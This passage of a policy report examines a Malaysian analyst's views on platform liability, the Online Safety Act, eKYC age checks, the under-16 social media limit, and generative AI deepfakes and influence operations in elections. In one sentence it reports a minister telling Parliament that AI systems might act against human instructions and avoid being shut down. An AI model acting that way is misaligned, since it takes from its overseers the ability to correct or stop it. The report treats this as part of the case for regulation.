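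The point about the code is the most damaging, because it is hard to argue for self-regulation after declining to take part in it. But the reply does not fully make the case for licensing. Scams on unlicensed platforms do not prove that licensed ones would carry fewer, and a licence alone does not show how many moderators speak Malay. Zainul and Khoo did not quite endorse MCMC's scheme either; they asked for a "balanced view" of it and encouraged people to stay sceptical of government overreach.

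Zainul distrusted both platforms and governments throughout the year. In March he wrote that platforms lack the democratic legitimacy to decide what speech is legal, and that governments might censor if they had the final word. In May he thought licensing should wait until the government had disclosed its files, but by July he would accept it with safeguards he didn't name. This was a real concession, because a government that already has its licensing rules has less reason to disclose anything. The difference may be partly due to the subject, since the May article was about speech in general and the July one was about scams, which hardly anyone defends.

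Under the 2026 rule, platforms do not have to apply, so officials cannot reject their applications. This eases one of his original fears, but removal requests remain as secret as before.

### Platforms as makers of defective products

In an August 2025 opinion article, which ISIS Malaysia lists as *Let's take a closer look at the rules Big Tech plays by*, Zainul compared technology companies to manufacturers. He asked readers to imagine a company that sold defective products because nobody oversaw it, it tested them too little, and perhaps it did not care. People injured by the products could usually make a claim against the company.

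The comparison works well for a platform's design. A company chooses endless scrolling, autoplay and late-night notifications, and it can change them regardless of what its users post. A Los Angeles jury has since accepted a version of this argument against Instagram and YouTube. Outmezguine writes in *Is Tech Facing Its Big Tobacco Moment?* that the plaintiffs avoided the US law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts by suing over the design, which the jury found defective. Outmezguine counts a US$375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico as another design case, but The Sun (2026) describes it as about Meta's failure to protect children from sexual predators.

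The comparison also helps answer the Asia Internet Coalition's warning about innovation. TeachPrivacy points out that cars have to meet safety standards, and few people complain that the standards have stopped carmakers from innovating.

The comparison with car safety is much weaker for what users post. Engineers can test whether a brake has failed, but Malaysians disagree about which posts on race or religion are harmful, and someone has to decide. If "defective" came to mean "carries posts the government considers harmful", the standard would be as vague as the one Zainul criticised in Section 233. Causation is also harder to prove, because a faulty brake endangers anyone who drives the car, while the same feed may harm one teenager but not another.

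### What the Online Safety Act requires

ONSA partly treats platforms like manufacturers. Since 1 January 2026 it has required them to assess the risks of their services and reduce harm before anyone complains. A company that does not comply faces a civil penalty of up to RM10 million.

Two codes fill in the detail, and both took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Aliran's *Can Malaysia's new online safety rules change platform behaviour?* (2026). Ravimalar (2026) explains how they fit into the Act:

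| Code | Part of the Act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Mitigation Code | Section 13 | Take measures to reduce users' exposure to harmful content |
| Child Protection Code | Section 18 | Safeguard child users |

Zainul told Ravimalar that Malaysia had until then acted "downstream", by removing posts, prosecuting their creators and checking facts after the harm had begun. ONSA acts "upstream", before the harm begins. Vetting advertisers, for instance, is an upstream measure because it means fewer fraudulent advertisements appear. Zainul thought the Act could protect users mainly through the duties it places on platforms, provided that platforms carried them out "genuinely and meaningfully".

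This follows from his earlier case against criminal penalties for users, since the burden now falls on the companies. A platform facing a large penalty may remove lawful posts too, to avoid being punished. Before the Act took effect, the Malaysian reform group Aliran argued in *Malaysia’s mandatory e-KYC plan risks eroding privacy and free expression* that the Act gave the authorities largely unchecked power to decide what counts as harmful. Zainul had a similar fear in May 2024. When he praised ONSA two years later, MCMC was supporting his research centre. Neither Ravimalar nor The Sun quotes him on disclosing removal requests.

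### Identity checks and anonymity

In mid-October 2025 Fahmi announced that platforms would have to verify users' identities, partly to keep out children under 13 (Kamil, 2025, *Fahmi*). By 23 November the government was planning to bar children up to 16. Platforms were to use electronic know-your-customer (eKYC), the kind of check banks use, in which a person submits an identity card, passport or national digital ID.

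The stabbing of a 16-year-old girl at a school in Bandar Utama had shocked the country, and the public was demanding firm action. Zainul and Khoo responded with *Keep the focus on protecting children, not removing online anonymity*, which ISIS Malaysia posted on 23 October. A month later, Zainul told Yusof (2025) that Malaysia could bar children from social media without requiring eKYC, and that whistleblowers and human-rights defenders may depend on anonymity. He said Britain and Australia did not rely solely on government documents.

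In May 2026 he described an alternative to Ravimalar. A user would prove their age to a separate service, which would issue a digital token stating only whether the person is over or under 16. The platform would see the token but not the identity card. This protects privacy only if the separate service keeps no record of where people use their tokens, or at least never shares it. Adults would still have to show someone a document.

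The token would also dissatisfy some supporters of eKYC, who want more than an age check. In The Sun Daily's *Social media age verification mechanism can help curb child grooming issues* (2025), Amirudin Abdul Wahab, head of the government agency CyberSecurity Malaysia, argued that eKYC would make fake profiles harder to create and help the authorities with tracking. Raman (2025) made a similar case for holding abusive users accountable. Zainul's proposal suits the aim of keeping children off social media, but a token that shows only that a user is over 16 cannot identify a scammer or a groomer, or help the police find out who wrote a post.

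Critics object to eKYC for that reason. Selvakumar Manickam, a professor at Universiti Sains Malaysia, warned in Malaysiakini's *Experts flag surveillance, data breach risks in social media eKYC plan* that officials could trace dissenting comments to individual identity cards. The Centre for Independent Journalism's *Press statement on eKYC* (2025) urged the government to halt the mandates and consult human rights groups. By contrast, a columnist argued in Free Malaysia Today's *Protecting children online isn’t mass surveillance* (2026) that talk of mass surveillance clouded the discussion, and cited a police and MCMC operation that uncovered over 880,000 files of child sexual abuse material and adult pornography.

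### The under-16 limit

Zainul supports the age limit itself. He told The Sun that it would prevent or delay harm such as anxiety and depression until children's brains are further developed. He dismissed the stricter teenage accounts that Meta had just introduced in Malaysia as "too little too late", citing reports that the company had known about the problem and still put growth first.

The evidence that a ban works is thin. The Sun's best example is Greystones, an Irish community where most parents agreed in 2023 to keep smartphones from their children until secondary school. Three years later, families reported being happier. But the parents acted voluntarily, and they restricted phones rather than social media accounts. Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025. Two months later, a survey of 1,027 teenagers found that 73% could still mostly use the platforms.

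Zainul replies that an imperfect rule is better than none. He told Ravimalar that society bans the sale of dangerous items to children although some still get them, and that a rule is "already a net positive" if even some children benefit. This holds only if the other children are no worse off. Robert Gass, UNICEF's representative in Malaysia, thought children shut out of the main platforms would probably move to places that are harder to monitor. Meta, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, made the same argument. A shopkeeper who checks a teenager's age keeps no copy of the identity card, so the comparison with dangerous items supports Zainul's token much better than it supports eKYC.

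In April 2026, 57 Malaysian civil society organisations endorsed a memorandum to the prime minister that raised two further objections. They warned that people without recognised identity documents, who already face discrimination, could lose access altogether. They also argued that the ban had no legal basis, because it would be introduced through the Child Protection Code, whose parent Act, ONSA, assumes that children will be online and requires platforms to make their services safer for them. A code that contradicts its parent Act would be an overreach by ministers, whatever the merits of the policy. Neither Ravimalar nor The Sun quotes Zainul on this point.

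### Enforcement in August 2026

Fahmi had expected platforms to have age checks by the middle of the year, but on 10 August 2026 Galvez (2026) reported in *Malaysia steps up social-media age checks, automated harmful-content removals* that MCMC had asked social media providers to explain why they were not complying. The platforms were still working on the two codes, including systems to remove scams and online gambling content automatically.

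## What has he said about generative AI?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Zainul has discussed them mostly in short comments to journalists. He treats them mainly as a new source of false information, a subject he was already studying.

### The 2023 election warning

The earliest AI item on his ISIS Malaysia page dates from 27 May 2023, when six states were about to hold elections. He told Chia (2023), a reporter for Free Malaysia Today, that the authorities should take seriously the risk of realistic fake material in election campaigns. But he did not expect such material at those elections, because bot accounts that could run a false campaign still took too much money and time to set up.

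He also doubted that bots would soon replace human cybertroopers. A bot would have to run by itself, write about politics and answer other users coherently, and he thought building one cost more than hiring someone to manage fake accounts. But he expected tools such as ChatGPT to help people produce propaganda more efficiently.

He called AI-generated images, video and audio the "dark horse" because voters tend to believe what they see. He did not apply the cost argument to them.

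He worried that people were adopting generative AI "quickly and quietly", without rules, disclosure or punishment for those who used it to spread disinformation. But he was "equally worried" that a rushed law would lead to censorship and make people afraid to speak. He had already criticised Malaysia's two broad laws against fake news.

### What happened to the cost barrier

The barrier has largely gone. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that it had disrupted a commercial operation aimed at Malaysian voters. The operators had used Claude to build a voter-targeting system for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, according to CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026). They had also failed to win a contract with MCMC. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters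 a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) adds that the operation had about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a made-up news outlet, and that Anthropic linked it to a technology company in Istanbul that sold influence services.

A company that sells such campaigns presumably expects to run them for less than its clients will pay. It is less clear how many of the accounts ran without a person behind them, which Zainul had thought would be too expensive. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's avatar, PMX.AI, which he launched in July 2026, is closer to that kind of automation. Its maker says in CNA's *Meet PMX.AI* (2026) that it can talk to voters, listen to their concerns and gather local opinion. It operates openly under his name, but a program that can do this could also run a fake account.

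The Malaysia Cyber Consumer Association warned in November 2026 that anyone with a smartphone and a 15-second audio clip could make a convincing fake video of a candidate, according to The Star's *Election deepfakes now ‘dangerously accessible’, says cyber consumer group* (2026).

Zainul (2026) pointed out in *Preparing for election campaigns in the age of AI* that ChatGPT came out 11 days after Malaysia's last general election, in November 2022. He thought the country was in some ways lucky not to have held a general election in 2024, when 72 countries voted amid fears that AI would wreak havoc. He saw the coming state elections in Johor and Negeri Sembilan as a chance to prepare for the next general election.

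In the Johor election, campaigners used AI heavily for posters and memes, according to The Star's *AI hits the campaign trail* (2026). In the Negeri Sembilan election, the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), a Barisan Nasional party, alleged that someone had used AI to edit a "vote-buying" video to frame the party. Malaysiakini's *MCA slams malicious AI-edited Chuah 'vote-buying' video aimed at framing party* (2026) quotes the MCA's secretary-general calling the video "extremely disgusting".

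The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, which reviews evidence from the 2024 elections, argues that people have overestimated the effect of generative AI on results. It is hard to reach large numbers of voters and harder to persuade them, and AI-driven targeting of small groups has worked less well than its sellers promise. If that still holds, a system covering 222 constituencies may have been less of a threat than it sounds, though the tools have improved a great deal since 2024.

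Malaysia mostly deals with deepfakes by having platforms remove them. Platforms took down 13,883 between January 2024 and October 2026 at MCMC's request, after complaints from the public, according to The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026). They removed 713 deepfakes of party leaders between January 2025 and mid-September 2026, according to Berita Harian's *713 kandungan imej deepfake babit pemimpin parti politik M’sia diturunkan penyedia khidmat* (2026). Some of the 713 may have been malicious and others satire, since the same software can make both. Zainul's 2024 argument for publishing removal requests is fairly strong here, because the government has an obvious interest in how people portray politicians.

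### The task force and the white paper

On 22 February 2024 the MP Syahredzan Johan asked the government to set up a task force on AI. A new tool could make realistic videos from a written prompt, and he feared that people would use it to attack political opponents or divide society. In an article published three days later, Zainul told Free Malaysia Today that the task force should include officials, academics, policy analysts, civil society groups and companies (Chia, 2024). He thought Malaysia had people with the right skills and that the government's challenge was to get them to advise it.

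He also warned against being "technophobic", saying a "knee-jerk" reaction could deprive Malaysia of the productivity gains AI might bring. When Chia asked whether the government should review the Penal Code, he said it should first identify the dangers AI posed to Malaysians.

Chia's article mentions that a firm in Hong Kong had already lost about US$26 million to a scammer who used a deepfake to pose as a chief executive. Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, so the case supports Zainul's advice to look for gaps before writing new offences.

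Zainul's colleagues Farlina Said, now ISIS Malaysia's director for cyber and technology policy, and Farah Nabilah, an analyst, wrote the institute's November 2024 white paper on AI, *Future of Malaysia’s AI governance*. In their acknowledgements, they write that Zainul, three others and the participants in a June 2024 workshop "assisted in this paper". They do not specify what Zainul did, and the recommendations are their own.

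Said and Nabilah argued that Malaysia should not rush into binding AI laws but could strengthen existing ones where they fell short. They judged that several laws, including the Child Act 2001 and the Penal Code, did not sufficiently protect people from deepfakes. They found that the ministries and agencies working on AI were poorly connected, and recommended a single policymaking body with the authority to coordinate them. They also proposed a centre for data governance and ethics, and an AI safety institute that would research safe use, advise the government and keep a record of harms.

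### What Malaysia has set up

The government established a National AI Office on 12 December 2024, ten months after Zainul's comments on a task force. There is no sign that his comments influenced the decision, and Syahredzan had asked first. In July 2026 the government launched a more formal successor, AI Malaysia, under the Digital Ministry, according to Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human values, national identity* (2026). At the launch, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo called for less reliance on government alone and more involvement from industry, academia and the public.

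Malaysia has also worked through ASEAN, which it chaired in 2025. That October, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing an ASEAN AI Safety Network to support research and help member states adopt AI safely. Malaysia is due to host the network's permanent secretariat, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

Gobind's ministry is still drafting an AI Governance Bill. In June 2026 he described it as a "preventive layer" on top of existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would face testing, stricter safety controls and human oversight, and that he expected to bring the bill to Parliament early in 2027. He told Parliament in November that the bill would also create a system for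 reporting AI incidents, so that the government could spot patterns and adjust its safeguards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that the government is also developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute within AI Malaysia, to research and test for risks and set standards.

On that timetable, Parliament will receive the bill about three years after Zainul warned against knee-jerk reactions, so it has not been rushed. His other worry, that the technology would spread before there were rules for it, has proved better founded, since Johor and Negeri Sembilan both voted while the bill was still a draft.

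Gobind's reasons for the bill go beyond deepfakes. In October 2026 he told Parliament that AI systems might act against human instructions and avoid being shut down, and cited reports by Anthropic, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026). ISIS Malaysia's list of Zainul's work up to 20 May 2026 has no titles about advanced AI, loss of control or AI safety institutions.

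### TikTok's Malaysian moderators

In October 2024, TikTok laid off hundreds of people in Malaysia, many of them content moderators. Sources put the number at more than 700, but TikTok later said it was fewer than 500 (Latiff, 2024, *ByteDance's TikTok cuts hundreds of jobs in shift towards AI content moderation*). The government had been pressing platforms to moderate more and would begin licensing them in less than three months.

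Zainul explained to Goh (2024) that human moderators' decisions help to train the AI. A ByteDance employee told Yusof (2024) that staff tagged videos that broke the rules, and the system learned from the tags. Zainul thought TikTok now trusted the system enough to manage with fewer moderators, and he expected the system to improve.

He doubted that AI was good enough yet. He told Yusof that it could be more efficient at the scale on which platforms work, but that "efficiency is no guarantee for effectiveness", and that no third party had assessed how accurate the platforms' systems were.

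TikTok responded to such doubts by saying that automated tools now removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. The figure seems to be the share of removals made by software. If so, it doesn't measure how many harmful posts stayed online or how many harmless ones were removed. An outside assessor could check for both mistakes in a sample of posts in Malay, Chinese and Tamil.

Zainul asked Goh why people expect high safety standards from producers of medicines, energy and cars but not from social media platforms. He developed the comparison the following year in his article on defective products. ONSA has since required platforms to assess their own risks, which still falls short of the outside assessment he found missing.

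The layoffs may not have simply replaced people with software. An employee told Yusof that external partners would take over most of the tasks, so other companies may have employed some human moderators. Benjamin Loh, a media scholar, told Yusof that AI was not yet reliable enough and that multilingual countries needed human moderators.

Neither article mentions Zainul's own consulting with TikTok, which is undated.

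### The durian farm image

In April 2025, authorities in Raub, a durian-growing district in the state of Pahang, were cutting down orchards they said stood illegally on state land. They felled more than 1,000 trees in a week, and farmers tried to stop them. The state's ruler had said the alleged trespassing made his blood boil.

A man then posted an AI-generated picture in Prompters Malaya, a Facebook group for people interested in generative AI. It showed a durian tree beside a clearing in deep forest, and his caption suggested that this was a "hidden spot" nobody had found. Members of the group would have had good reason to suspect that the picture was synthetic, but someone shared it elsewhere without that context, and people took it as evidence of more illegal farms. MCMC questioned the man who first posted it, according to Azmi (2025).

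The image was persuasive partly because it fitted what people already suspected. Perhaps nobody meant to deceive anyone, since the man may have been playing with a new tool and those who shared his picture may have believed it. MCMC questioned the original poster, although the trouble began when other people shared the image without its context. The image probably did limited damage, since the dispute was already weeks old and concerned real orchards, but it added to suspicion of the farmers when tempers were high.

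Zainul told Azmi that the public must learn how realistic AI images have become and treat them with caution. He thought this was especially true of video because people are used to believing what they see.

Awareness would have helped in Raub if it had made people ask where the picture came from before they shared it. In 2020, Zainul recommended searching for earlier uses of an image, which might have led them back to Prompters Malaya. But people can know that fakes exist without being able to tell which pictures are fake. Synthetic media can look authentic "even to trained viewers", according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *When AI meets the ballot box*. People who suspect a picture is fake also need somewhere to check it, and ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, found in 2024 that Malaysia lacked robust and trusted fact-checking of political information.

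Too much suspicion is also harmful. In Gabon, many people dismissed a real video of the president as a deepfake amid rumours about his health, and the confusion contributed to political instability. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a related danger called the "liar's dividend", in which public figures can dismiss real evidence as AI-generated because people already fear fakes. Someone with an illegal orchard in Raub could dismiss a genuine photograph of it in the same way.

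A label that stayed with the picture when people shared it would have addressed the lost context more directly. In 2023 Zainul had complained about the lack of "transparency disclosures" for AI, which could include such labels, but Azmi quotes him only on awareness. Loh told Azmi that the government could do more to raise awareness, but doubted that it was committed to regulating a technology it was promoting so heavily.

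Other fakes do harm even when nobody believes them. The same month, police arrested a 16-year-old suspected of selling AI-generated pornographic images of classmates and former students. Teaching viewers to recognise such images as fake does little to help the people in them, who need the images taken down and the seller stopped.
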